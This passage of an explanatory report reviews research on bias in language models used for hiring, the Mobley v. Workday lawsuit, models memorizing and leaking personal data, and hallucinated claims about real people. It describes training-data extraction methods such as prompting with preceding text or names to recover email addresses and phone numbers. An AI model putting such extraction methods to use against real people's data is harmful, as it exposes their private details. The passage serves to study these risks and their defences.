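To study text, Guilbeault and colleagues examined nine language models. One was GPT-2 Large, which OpenAI trained mainly on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The team used the model's internal vectors to place 3,495 social categories on one scale from female to male and another from young to old. Positions on the two scales had a correlation of 0.87, with "intern" and "secretary" towards the young and female ends and "chairman of the board" towards the old and male ends. The other eight models showed the same pattern.

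This is strong evidence that language models link women with youth. But the team did not count words in the corpora, so the same measurement is their evidence both that the text is skewed and that the models learned the skew. Inferring a skew in the text from a skew in the model takes a small assumption for GloVe, whose vectors are close to a summary of word counts, and a larger one for GPT-4, which the team also tested.

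### What image searches did to people's guesses

Skewed pictures can also affect hiring without any language model, by changing what employers believe. Guilbeault and colleagues tested this in an experiment that 459 American adults completed. One group searched Google Images for a picture of each of 22 occupations, uploaded it and then estimated the average age of people in that job. A control group uploaded pictures of unrelated things, such as apples and guitars, before making the same estimates.

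In the first group, people who had uploaded a picture of a woman gave age estimates 5.46 years lower than people who had uploaded one of a man for the same occupation. This figure overstates the pictures' effect, because participants chose the pictures themselves. Someone who already imagines art teachers as young women may well pick a picture of a young woman.

People in the control group had not searched for pictures of workers, but they also gave lower ages, by 2.15 years, for occupations they thought of as mostly female. Searching for pictures widened this gap by 0.84 years, which is a better estimate of the pictures' effect.

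Members of the control group also recommended hiring younger people in occupations they associated with women. This links the stereotype to hiring preferences but cannot show that the pictures changed those preferences, since this group had not looked at any.

### ChatGPT's invented applicants

Finally, the team asked ChatGPT to write résumés. Each prompt in the main test gave a name and an occupation and asked for a date of birth, a graduation date, years of relevant experience and a list of skills. Running each combination of 32 names and 54 occupations 20 times produced 34,560 résumés. On average, the invented women were 1.6 years younger than the invented men, had graduated 1.3 years later and had 0.92 fewer years of experience.

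The team then had ChatGPT score the résumés from 1 to 100. Older applicants got higher scores, and age helped men more than women. Controlling for occupation and name, each additional year of age was associated with about 0.04 more points, so a 1.6-year gap corresponds to less than a tenth of a point. Differences this small could still matter to an employer who interviews only the top few of several hundred applicants, because the average scores were clustered in the mid-90s.

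The model gave its highest scores to older men, which put older women at a disadvantage. Among young applicants, it put men at a disadvantage by scoring them lower than women.

The experiment also differs from real hiring because ChatGPT scored people it had made up, and no employer acted on the scores. A real applicant supplies her own dates and jobs, so the model does not have to generate them. Its guesses would matter if she let it fill in missing details and did not correct them, or if a screening tool had to infer experience from an incomplete résumé.

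The link back to the web is also an inference, because the team used GPT-4o mini and OpenAI has not disclosed the model's training data. Stanford News' *Researchers uncover AI bias against older working women* reports that such secrecy makes it nearly impossible to know exactly how these models acquire their biases, and quotes Guilbeault as saying that the causal explanation "is likely complex". The Science News headline states as fact that biased online images train AI to see women as younger. Web data is a plausible source of the bias because the stereotype is widespread online, but the people who rated answers during post-training might also have introduced it.

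The model is also old, and companies have released several generations of models since the test. The paper dates the test to June 2024, but OpenAI released GPT-4o mini that July, so the date or the version may be slightly wrong.

### Audits with matched résumés

A better test of a hiring decision keeps the résumé the same and changes only the name. Labour economists developed this method to study human employers. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) describes two famous examples. In a 2004 study of employers in Boston and Chicago, applicants with distinctively white names received 50 per cent more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names. In a 2022 study of about 83,000 applications to 108 large companies, the gap in callback rates was 1.6 percentage points.

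Gao and colleagues gave the same kind of test to 14 language models. They built 24,024 pairs of candidates for real entry-level job postings, identical except for a white or Black name. Each model saw one candidate at a time and answered yes or no to a phone interview. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, said yes only to the white candidate in 953 pairs and only to the Black candidate in 443. Its gap was therefore

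(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points

In the other 94 per cent of pairs, both candidates got the same answer. A separate comparison of male and female names used 48,048 pairs. The table gives results for six of the models.

| Model | Race gap (percentage points) | Gender gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.12 in favour of white names | 1.92 in favour of men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | No clear gap | 5.80 in favour of women |
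| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.04 in favour of Black names | 2.12 in favour of women |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.67 in favour of Black names | 0.18 in favour of women |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.37 in favour of Black names | No clear gap |
| GPT-5.4 mini | No clear gap | No clear gap |

Nine of the 13 newer models significantly favoured Black names, and none significantly favoured white ones. Two of those nine results, including Gemini's, are weak enough that they could be due to chance, given how many models were tested. Most of the newer models also favoured women.

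Gao and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 reproduced a preference in its pretraining data, that later post-training overcorrected it, and that newer methods are more neutral. This fits Törnberg's finding that recent models rate people with Black and Arab names as more hireable. But the trend rests on a single model from 2023, and Gao's team could not examine any company's training data or methods. Still, newer models also learn from the web, so a reversal between model generations is evidence that a skewed corpus does not by itself determine whom a model will favour.

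Other audits have had different results. *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) tested three models on more than 500 résumés and 500 job descriptions in nine occupations. It found a significant preference for white-associated names in 85.1 per cent of tests and for female-associated names in only 11.1 per cent. These figures measure how often a preference appeared, not how large it was.

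In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), Gaebler, Goel and colleagues altered names and other clues to identity in real applications for teaching jobs in a large American school district, then had models assess them. The assessments differed moderately, mostly in favour of women and racial minorities. In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (2025), An, Huang and colleagues had five models score about 361,000 résumés. Women scored higher than men with similar qualifications, but Black men scored lower.

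That last result shows how an average can hide opposite effects within a group. If a model raised Black women's scores by three points and lowered Black men's by one, an audit with equal numbers of each would show an average advantage of one point for Black applicants, even though the model had lowered the scores of half of them.

### How the task changes the answer

Some of the disagreement comes from differences in what the models were doing. Wilson and Caliskan used embedding models, which turn a document into a vector. Software then ranks résumés by how close their vectors are to that of the job description. An embedding model doesn't answer whether a candidate is hireable, so any training that teaches chatbots to treat names fairly may have no effect. The name is part of the résumé's text, so it can shift the vector slightly. Wilson and Caliskan found that résumé length and how often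 the name appeared in a corpus also affected which résumés were selected.

That slight shift can lead to a rejection when candidates are ranked, but a yes-or-no question about each candidate often fails to reveal it. Suppose a model rates two candidates at 81 and 80. If the test asks whether each deserves an interview and the threshold is 60, both get one. If the employer can interview only one, the candidate rated 80 is rejected. In dialect experiments by Kondapally and colleagues, bias grew when models rated two texts side by side, which suggests that comparison can also change the ratings themselves.

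The wording of the job advertisement also affects how models score candidates. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) varied this wording for six models. Assertive, competitive language lowered their recommendation scores for women, and cooperative language partly reversed the effect. Language that subtly signals who would not fit in lowered the scores of non-white candidates much more. The main cause was an explicit label stating the candidate's group. An employer could remove this label, but names, universities and clubs can still reveal the group.

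Gao and colleagues held age and experience constant within each pair, while Guilbeault and colleagues let the model generate them. A model could therefore treat identical résumés equally and still write weaker ones for women. The shift towards female characters after post-training is not evidence that a model will rate a woman's application fairly. Gao and colleagues also switched off the newer OpenAI models' reasoning, which might have affected the results, because reasoning reduced some models' bias in Apsel and Jones's word-sorting test.

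Gaps in percentage points can also mislead. In the Boston and Chicago study, the callback rates were about 9.7 per cent for white names and 6.5 per cent for Black ones, a gap of 3.2 points. Black applicants were called back at 67 per cent of the white rate. If a model accepted 80 per cent of white applicants and 76.8 per cent of Black ones, the gap would again be 3.2 points, but the ratio would be 96 per cent. American regulators often treat a ratio below 80 per cent as a warning sign, and only the first result falls below that level.

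Even a biased tool may be an improvement on the people it replaces. Suppose employers follow a tool's advice for a share *r* of applications and recruiters decide the rest on their own. If *m* is the gap in the tool's advice and *h* is the gap in the recruiters' decisions, the overall gap is

*r* × *m* + (1 − *r*) × *h*

If *h* is 1.6 points in favour of white applicants and *r* is one half, using GPT-3.5 Turbo as the tool would raise the overall gap to 1.86 points. Using GPT-4o mini, which favoured Black names by 0.61 points in the same audit, would reduce it to about 0.5. This calculation assumes that the tool and the recruiters approve similar shares of applicants. It also measures only the overall gap, and a person whom a tool rejects because of her name has a complaint even if the tool narrows that gap.

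### Bias inside a model and bias in use

Tests of a model's internal associations are easy to run, but they may not predict how it will behave in a product. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2021) examined this in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*. They made some word vectors more biased and others less so, then built hundreds of systems from them. Some systems worked out whom a pronoun referred to, and others detected hate speech. The researchers compared each system's errors with the bias of its vectors on the association test devised by Caliskan and colleagues.

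Researchers found no reliable correlation, across tasks and languages, between bias in word vectors and bias in the finished systems that use them. One likely reason is that developers train each system further on examples of its own task. A hate-speech detector can learn a new bias from badly labelled examples, or learn to ignore an association in its word vectors. A developer who removes a stereotype from the vectors therefore cannot assume the finished product will be fairer.

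In the study of job advertisements, association tests found the same stereotypes as the hiring simulations did. This does not necessarily contradict the result from Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues, because two tests can both find bias in a set of models but disagree about which model is worst. Someone choosing a hiring tool needs to know which is worst. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues used older word vectors, so their result does not settle how well today's internal tests perform, but it does put the burden of proof on anyone who presents an association score as a forecast of discrimination.

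### Mentions of a disease and rates of a disease

In *Cross-Care*, Chen, Gallifant and colleagues (2024) counted how often the names of 89 diseases appeared near words for racial and gender groups in The Pile, an open training corpus that includes web pages, books and scientific papers. They compared these counts with American disease rates and with the probabilities that language models assigned to sentences linking each group to each disease. The models' associations between groups and diseases differed substantially from the real rates. Several post-training methods did little to make these associations consistent across languages.

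A corpus could mislead a model about risk even if it mentioned patients of each race in proportion to their numbers. Suppose a disease affects 2 per cent of Black adults and 1 per cent of white adults, in a country with five times as many white adults. There will be five white patients for every two Black patients, so a proportional corpus will mention white patients more often. A model that treated frequent mentions as a sign of high risk would wrongly rate white adults as the higher-risk group. Writers may also mention a patient's race mainly when it seems relevant or unusual, as caption writers do with gender.

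*Cross-Care* provides good evidence about data and models, but it measures the probability of sentences rather than diagnoses. A tool used by doctors would also have symptoms and test results, which might or might not outweigh the association. To show that the association harms patients, researchers would need to know what the tool advised, what the doctors did and how the patients fared.

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues had much of that evidence for a different tool, which American health systems used to choose patients for extra care (*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, 2019). The tool predicted medical spending as a stand-in for illness. Less is spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. Removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients selected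 for extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The developers had trained the tool on insurance records, with no scraped text, and the error came from their choice to predict spending.

### Mobley v. Workday

A leading American lawsuit over AI hiring also concerns data that did not come from the web. Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software, and all of them rejected him. He sued Workday in February 2023.

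Clearinghouse's case history, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, reports that in the main ruling, in July 2024, Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims that Workday had discriminated intentionally and that it was an employment agency. She let the disparate impact claims, which do not require proof of intent, continue. She cited the number of rejections, their timing (one came less than an hour after Mobley applied) and the allegation that Workday's systems "rely on biased training data". At that stage a judge asks only whether the allegations are plausible.

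According to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that Workday uses information about its customers' existing workforces to train its software to identify desirable applicants. If a company had mostly hired young white men, the software might learn to prefer similar applicants. Workday disputes this. The two sides are not arguing about scraped web data.

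The case could still affect tools built on web-trained models. The plaintiffs must show that a particular practice caused a disparity, but they do not have to identify which training examples were responsible. The case also tests whether a software company can be liable when its customers make the final decisions, as Workday says its customers did.

In May 2025, Judge Lin provisionally allowed people aged 40 and over to join the age claim as a group. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) says this step has a "low bar". More than 15,000 people have joined. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that in July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal early on whether federal age law allows job applicants to bring disparate impact claims. In September, the plaintiffs asked her to certify a class action over race, sex, age and disability.

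Workday opposed that request on 10 November 2026 and asked the judge to break up the age group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its arguments, several of which dispute the link between its tools and the plaintiffs' losses. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the 15,000. It says the plaintiffs' expert gave no opinion on causation and did not analyse age, because the data contained no ages. It adds that the plaintiffs describe the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

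That last comparison is weaker evidence than it seems. By the plaintiffs' figures, Workday's customers received more than 356 million applications in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about one for every 13 applications. Most people would therefore report mostly rejections from both sets of employers, even if the software was biased. A useful comparison would measure how often similar applicants of different races and ages advanced at each set of employers. The judge will hear both of Workday's requests on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

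## When a model repeats personal information it was trained on

A model trained on web text may reproduce personal information from it, such as Nora Telfer's dismissed theft charge. Researchers call this memorization if the model outputs specific training content that could not be guessed from the prompt. This condition is hard to apply to personal information because email addresses and phone numbers follow patterns, and a model that has learned the patterns can produce a correct address that was not in its training data.

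### Verbatim, associative and extractable memorization

Suppose a choir's newsletter in a training corpus ends with "To join us, ring Nora Telfer on", followed by her home number. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, distinguish three ways a model might reveal the number.

| Kind of memorization | What the prompt contains |
|---|---|
| Verbatim | The words that come just before the number in the newsletter |
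| Associative | Telfer's name, or something else about her |
| Extractable | A general request for phone numbers that mentions nobody |

Verbatim memorization is the easiest kind to demonstrate, but it is often of little use to a stranger looking for someone's details. Huang, Shao and Chang (2022), in *Are Large Pre-Trained Language Models Leaking Your Personal Information?*, point out that anyone who can supply the words before an email address has probably already found the page that contains it. Extractable memorization exposes whoever happens to come up, so someone looking for Telfer in particular needs the model to have linked the number with her name.

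### Repetition, model size and prompt length

*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) was an early demonstration that a model trained on web pages could reveal private individuals' details. The researchers generated 600,000 short passages with GPT-2, then used software to pick out 1,800 that looked copied. They searched for these online, and OpenAI checked them against the training data, confirming that 604 contained memorized text. Most of it was harmless, such as news headlines and software licences, but 46 passages named individuals outside the news and 16 gave private individuals' contact details. These counts are a minimum, since the team inspected only a small part of the model's output.

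Two years later, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, measured what makes memorization more likely. They split training passages into a beginning and a continuation of 50 tokens, or about 25 words. They gave a model the beginning and had it always pick the likeliest next token. A passage counted as memorized if the model produced the continuation exactly. (They call such a passage "extractable", although it is an example of verbatim memorization in the table above.)

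Memorization rose with the size of the model, the number of copies of the passage in the corpus and the length of the prompt. A model ten times larger completed about 19 percentage points more of the passages. The largest model tested, with six billion parameters, completed 33 per cent when given 50 tokens of the original text and 65 per cent when given 450. These percentages are far higher than they would be for ordinary training text, because the researchers deliberately included many heavily repeated passages. They estimate that the same model had memorized at least 1 per cent of its corpus. *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) confirms the effects of repetition and model size.

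As a control, Carlini and colleagues also gave the same passages to GPT-2, which had been trained on a different corpus. GPT-2 completed about 6 per cent of them, mostly number sequences and stock phrases, while a model of similar size trained on the passages completed 40 per cent. Most of that 40 per cent must therefore be memorized, but some text is so predictable that a model can complete it without having been trained on it.

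The best evidence on models repeating personal information comes from *On the Privacy of LLMs* by Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026). The team used staff emails from Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001. The emails later became public and are part of The Pile, the open corpus on which all seven of the tested models were trained. The team collected 315,000 outputs from these models and searched them for 86,689 email addresses known to be in the corpus.

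| Times the address appears in the corpus | Addresses | Recovered at least once | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,806 | 3 | 0.2 per cent |
| 2 to 5 | 39,037 | 125 | 0.3 per cent |
| 6 to 13 | 28,192 | 189 | 0.7 per cent |
| 14 to 49 | 13,232 | 335 | 2.5 per cent |
| 50 or more | 4,422 | 1,191 | 26.9 per cent |

The rate barely changes up to 13 appearances and then climbs steeply. Email archives repeat addresses far more than most websites do, because an address in a signature appears in every message its owner sends and in every reply that quotes one. A number that appears once in a single newsletter, like Telfer's, would be in the top row.

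### An address anyone could guess

Telfer's employer gives all its staff email addresses of the form firstname.lastname@company. A user asks a chatbot for hers, and it gives the correct one. The output alone doesn't show whether the model memorized her address in training or inferred it from the format.

Huang and colleagues faced this problem with the same Enron emails, so they excluded Enron's own addresses, which followed such a pattern, and tested 3,238 others. The largest model recovered 8.8 per cent of these when given the 200 tokens before each address. It recovered at most 1.24 per cent when the prompt gave only the owner's name in a typical email format. The same prompt succeeded 0.19 per cent of the time on addresses that were not in the training text, so most of the 1.24 per cent depended on training.

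Leakage looked much worse when the prompt also revealed the domain, the part after the @ sign. Given five examples from the same domain, the model got 37 per cent of the addresses right. But a simple rule that copied the pattern of the examples, without using a model, got 47 per cent right. Reporting only the 37 per cent would have made guessing look like a serious leak.

Abusive emails are equally unpleasant for Telfer whether the model memorized her address or guessed it, which is why Makhlouf and colleagues count any correct address as an exposure. But a stranger who knows her name and employer could have worked out the address unaided, so the model has added little by giving it. Revealing her home number would add more, because nobody could derive it from her name.

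The difference also determines which remedy would work. Removing her address from the corpus and retraining would help if the model had copied it. If the model was applying her company's pattern, it would still produce the address after retraining, and the developer would have to stop the product from giving out any private addresses.

### Two studies with very different rates

For *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) used software to find email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses (numbers that identify devices on a network) in The Pile, then checked a sample by hand and confirmed 483 genuine items. They prompted models from the Pythia family with up to 80 tokens of the text before each item. The largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, completed 13.6 per cent of the items exactly, including 19.6 per cent of the email addresses (42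 out of 214) but only 3 to 5 per cent of the phone numbers. The smallest, with 160 million parameters, completed 2.3 per cent of the email addresses.

Luo and colleagues tested models in 32 languages and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They argue that hints in the prompt explain most of the apparent leakage.

| | Subramani and colleagues | Luo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model | Pythia, 6.9 billion parameters | mGPT, 13 billion parameters |
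| Corpus | The Pile | mC4, web pages in many languages |
| Email addresses tested | 214 | Roughly 49,000 |
| Recovered from the preceding text | 19.6 per cent | 1.08 per cent |
| Recovered from the owner's name | Not tested | 0.06 per cent |
| Check for hints in the prompt | None | Overlap between prompt and answer |

To measure hints, Luo and colleagues find the longest run of characters that the prompt and the answer share, and divide its length by the length of the answer:

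overlap = length of longest shared run / length of answer

If a web page lists the fax number 212 555 0142 just before the phone number 212 555 0143, the two numbers share their first nine digits, so their overlap is 9/10 = 0.9. The team adapted this measure for each type of information.

Overlap with the prompt averaged 0.90 for the email addresses that the largest model recovered from the preceding text and 0.50 for those it missed. When the team counted only cases with an overlap below 0.5, recovery fell almost to zero in every language. For many of the recovered phone numbers, the prompt already contained a nearly identical number. When the prompt gave a name instead, about 80 per cent of the recovered addresses were Gmail addresses, most of which closely matched the owner's name.

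A low recovery rate without hints does not prove that the model was guessing when it had them. If the newsletter gave Telfer's address as nora.telfer@gmail.com, a model could have memorized it, but the overlap rule would exclude it because her name appears in the prompt. Luo and colleagues found better evidence of guessing by testing addresses that were not in the training text. When the overlap was high, the models gave these addresses about the same probabilities as addresses from the training text, and sometimes completed the unseen ones correctly.

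But hints cannot explain most of the difference between the two studies. Even before any correction for hints, Subramani and colleagues' rate for email addresses was 18 times Luo and colleagues'. Differences between the corpora are a more likely cause. The Pile contains email archives in which the same addresses recur, while Luo and colleagues kept only passages that contained an email address, a phone number and exactly one person's name. That selection probably excluded many long email threads. The models also differ in design and in how many languages they learned, and neither study isolates the effect of any of these differences.

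Subramani and colleagues show that Pythia, a fairly small model, can complete many real addresses when it receives the right text, which is a good reason for developers to remove addresses before training. They did not check whether Pythia could have guessed the 42 addresses, so it may not have memorized all of them. Luo and colleagues show that tests of this kind can greatly overstate what a stranger could learn from a name. Their result applies to the mGPT models and may not hold for a model trained on heavily repeated addresses.

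### From a percentage to a number of people

Subramani and colleagues estimate that The Pile contains about 12.6 million email addresses. Multiplying this by 19.6 per cent gives nearly 2.5 million, but a user could obtain far fewer addresses than that from the model.

The 12.6 million are appearances, and the same address can appear many times. A corpus might contain 1,000 different addresses, of which 10 appear 100 times each and 990 appear once, for a total of 1,990 appearances. A model that memorizes only the 10 repeated addresses can complete 1,000 of those appearances, or about 50 per cent, but it has memorized 1 per cent of the addresses.

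The user would also need the original text that precedes each address, which means having The Pile, and anyone who has The Pile can simply search it for addresses. The rate is uncertain by about five percentage points either way, because the sample had only 214 addresses. It also may not hold for the corpus as a whole, because the team sampled separately from five kinds of source, including academic writing and dialogue.

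Makhlouf and colleagues come closer to measuring what a user could obtain. They recovered 1,843 of the 86,689 Enron addresses, or 2.1 per cent, across all their models and prompts. Some of their prompts used the opening words of real emails, which few users would have. But the figure is a minimum for the corpus, because they did not look for real addresses from outside the Enron emails.

Their work also shows why counting strings that look like email addresses is a poor way to measure leakage. In one test, a model with 1.3 billion parameters produced an average of 1,632 different email-like strings from 5,000 prompts, but only 27 matched an Enron address in its training data. An earlier study of the same model had reported 245 addresses without separating real ones from invented ones.

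Larger models wrote a higher proportion of real email addresses. When the prompts contained no text from real emails, the share of addresses that matched Enron addresses rose from 0.3 per cent for the smallest model to 7.5 per cent for the largest, the six-billion-parameter GPT-J. GPT-J produced an average of 374 real addresses in each run of 5,000 prompts.

This seems to conflict with Luo and colleagues' finding that models reveal almost nothing without hints. When they asked their largest model for email addresses in general, it produced 140 real ones, a 0.29 per cent success rate, and many of the results were general contact points such as "info@". Differences in how often the addresses were repeated may explain much of the gap. Some of GPT-J's 374 addresses may also be guesses, since a model that has learned Enron's address pattern can apply it to common names. But recovery rose sharply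 for addresses that appear 50 times or more, which suggests that exposure to particular addresses, or at least to their owners' names, mattered a great deal.

### Commercial chatbots and image generators

Outsiders cannot repeat this check on ChatGPT or Gemini, because it requires the training data, which the companies keep secret. Outsiders can show that a chatbot gave out someone's real number, but they can seldom show that it came from the training data.

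According to Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number*, a Spanish engineer received at least eight misdirected calls or messages in three months after the two chatbots gave his personal number to customers of pharmacies and other businesses. Monitor's *Klepetalniki razkrivajo zasebne telefonske številke*, a Slovenian reprint of an MIT Technology Review report, describes how strangers looking for a lawyer, a designer or a locksmith called a Reddit user for about a month, reportedly because Google's AI had sent them.

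Neither case has an established cause. The model might have memorized the number and attached it to the wrong business, a search tool might have fetched a page with a mistake, or the model might have invented a number that happened to belong to someone. The cases show that chatbots can expose people to nuisance, but they don't show how often this happens, and they are weak evidence of memorization.

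The evidence that commercial models memorize other kinds of text is firmer. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) notes that researchers had extracted training text word for word from earlier versions of ChatGPT, and finds that extraction remains a risk in commercial models despite safeguards such as training them to refuse. But books are a poor guide to whether models memorize private phone numbers, because passages from a famous novel may appear on thousands of websites.

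Companies also test their own models for memorization. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) note in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information in Language Model Training* that such audits, including Google's for its Gemini and Gemma models, often cover personal information but usually examine only the final model. The tendency of larger models to memorize more suggests that today's much larger models could memorize more than Pythia or GPT-J, but their developers may also have filtered the data better and trained the models to withhold private details. The published experiments on open models cannot show which effect is stronger.

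Image generators can memorize photographs. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Nicholas Carlini and others took 350,000 of the most repeated pictures in Stable Diffusion's training data and used each caption as a prompt 500 times. They found about a hundred near-copies, roughly 0.03 per cent of the pictures tested, and many were photographs of recognizable people. The rate is probably lower for pictures that appear only once in the training data. But when a caption is just a person's name, a user can enter it as a prompt without having seen the picture.

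### Deduplication and scrubbing

The figures on repetition strongly support deduplication. If the recovery rate for addresses that appear once had applied to every Enron address, Makhlouf and colleagues' models would have recovered about 144 addresses instead of 1,843. This estimate is rough because the rate for single appearances is based on only three recovered addresses.

Ordinary deduplication would not achieve a reduction that large, because it removes only copies of documents. A hundred different emails with the same signature would all stay in the corpus, each with the sender's address. Carlini and colleagues also found some memorized passages that had only a few copies, and concluded that deduplication would not fully prevent leaks.

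Similar text can lead a model to repeat personal information even when that information appears only once in its training data. Borkar and colleagues inserted Enron email addresses into Wikipedia articles, using each address once, and trained GPT-2 further on the result. In 177 cases, the model did not produce an address right after training on it, but did after training on other people's addresses. When the team repeated that stretch of training without the text that shared names with those addresses, all but 10 stopped appearing. A model might therefore reveal one person's address because it later trained on the address of someone who shares their name.

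Scrubbing removes the personal details themselves. Developers usually use pattern-matching software to find them, because more sophisticated tools are too slow for trillions of tokens. Subramani and colleagues built improved detectors and checked the results by hand. They estimated that in The Pile, about 77 per cent of the detected email addresses were genuine, but only 22 per cent of the detected phone numbers in the usual American format were. One false alarm was 2147483647, which has ten digits and begins with a Dallas area code, but is the largest whole number that many computer programs can store in a standard format. A scrubber that deleted it would damage computer code without protecting anyone.

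Older detectors were worse. Almost none of the items that the previous best tool flagged as phone numbers in The Pile were phone numbers. The makers of Dolma, the corpus behind the early Olmo models, used that tool to remove personal information. Subramani and colleagues measured how many detections were correct but not how many real addresses and numbers the software missed, which is what matters to the people concerned.

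Even a perfect detector of details such as email addresses and phone numbers would miss most of what people want to keep private. The sentence "Police charged Telfer with theft in 2015" contains neither. Removing every name would hide who was charged, but it would also remove the names of authors, politicians and scientists whom users ask about. Luo and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Nils Lukas and others in which personal information still leaked after scrubbing.

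### Unlearning, and the people it can expose

Deletion requests are harder to fulfill for a trained language model than for a search engine. A search engine can remove a page from its index, but a language model stores what it has learned across its weights, so the developer has no entry about Telfer to delete. Staufer (2025), in *What Should LLMs Forget?*, points out that unlearning methods, which try to remove particular information from a trained model, assume that the developer already knows what the model has learned about the person.

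Staufer tested 15 open models on five facts, such as occupation and place of birth, about each of 200 people. The test compared the probability of the true answer with those of 100 false ones across 11 phrasings, and adjusted for what the model would predict from a similar name. The eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 ranked the true answer first 38.8 per cent of the time for well-known people and 22.4 per cent for lesser-known ones. All 200 had entries in Wikidata, a public database, so the second figure probably overstates how often the model would rank the true answer first for someone like Telfer.

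The most reliable form of unlearning is to remove the data and train again, which is very expensive for a large model. Borkar and colleagues found that even this can expose other personal information. They trained GPT-2 on text containing Enron email addresses, collected the addresses it revealed in response to 25,000 prompts, deleted those addresses and repeated the training. The new model no longer revealed them, but it revealed others that the first model had not. The same prompts stopped producing addresses only after four rounds of deletion. Deleting a random tenth of the addresses also exposed new ones.

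Chance differences between training runs do not explain this. The team retrained the model five times without deleting anything, and those models always revealed fewer new addresses than the models trained after deletions. The original model had already given the newly exposed addresses unusually high probabilities. A model that always outputs the most likely continuation may rank one address first and another close behind, so deleting the first can move the second to the top.

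Deletion can still be useful overall, and the finding is no reason to refuse Telfer's request. In a related experiment, a model trained on all the addresses revealed 283 of them, while one trained on half revealed only 57. Deleting personal information on a large scale therefore reduced the total, even if a few people became more exposed. Adding addresses increased the number that leaked from an existing group by up to about 7.5 times. A developer who deletes one person's data should still test whether the new model reveals other people's.

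These experiments added addresses to small models in later training, so the effect might be weaker when a developer removes a few pages from a web-scale corpus. Borkar and colleagues did not test cheaper unlearning methods, which adjust a model without retraining it. Staufer cites research in which people recovered supposedly unlearned information through further training or adversarial prompts. Filters that block a name or number in a product's output are even cheaper, but they leave the information in the model.

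### Suppression that only looks successful

Suppression changes a model's internal activity while it generates text, much as steering does for toxicity. One version uses a sparse autoencoder, software that breaks this activity into many features. Researchers look for a feature that is active when the model is about to produce, say, a phone number, and weaken that feature. They usually judge success by whether the correct number becomes less likely.

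A model can pass that test and still reveal personal information. Suppose the probability of the correct next digit falls from 0.9 to 0.5. Its natural logarithm, the usual measure, falls by 0.59, which looks like a clear improvement. But if the other nine digits share the remaining 0.5, the correct digit is still the most likely, and a model that always picks the most likely digit will still produce it.

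In *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this method more strictly. They trained three models, with eight or nine billion parameters each, on invented medical notes that included names, patient numbers, phone numbers and email addresses. They then tried to suppress each type of information at three depths in each model, for a total of 36 cases. In 17 of them, the average log probability fell by at least 0.3, which counts as success by the usual measure.

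The stricter tests also required that the correct tokens drop in the model's ranking of possible next tokens, and that changing the chosen feature have at least five times the effect of a random change of the same size. Only one of 36 cases passed. At one depth in Google's Gemma 2, random changes reduced the probability of all four types of information more than changes to the chosen features did. The apparent success there came from disturbing the model and had little to do with finding where the information was stored.

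Such disturbance can make a model worse at other tasks. In two of the cases that failed, suppression lowered the model's scores on medical and general knowledge tests by 12 to 34 points, while in the one case that passed, it changed them by no more than a point. Failing the stricter tests does not prove that the information would still leak, since a badly disturbed model may also stop reciting phone numbers. Lee and colleagues tested only methods based on sparse autoencoders, so other forms of suppression or unlearning may not fail in the same way.

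## False statements about real people

A chatbot can also harm people with claims that appear nowhere in its training text. Suppose a landlord asks one about Nora Telfer, and it falsely replies that she went to prison for theft. Researchers call a fluent false statement like this a hallucination whatever its cause, even if a web page contains it. The same statement could arise in at least five ways.

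| Route | How it could happen to Telfer | State of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a false source | An arrest-photo site calls her a "convicted thief" and the model repeats it | False |
| Repeating an outdated truth | A 2015 report that she faces trial comes back in the present tense | True when written |
| Merging people who share a name | Another Nora Telfer did go to prison, and the model combines the two women | Accurate |
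| Filling a gap | The corpus has almost nothing about her, so the model writes a plausible life story | Accurate but thin |
| Misreading a page | A search tool fetches an accurate court report, and the model takes a witness for the defendant | Accurate |

Only the arrest-photo site adds an outright falsehood to the corpus. The old report was true when it was published, and in the last three cases every page could be accurate. A model trained on a corpus with every error removed would therefore still produce false statements about people.

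### False and outdated pages

When people blame bad data, they are usually thinking of models copying false statements from it. In the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), four Canadian regulators objected that OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 partly on social media and discussion forums, where people post their opinions of each other. They considered such material "not well suited" to training models that would answer factual questions.

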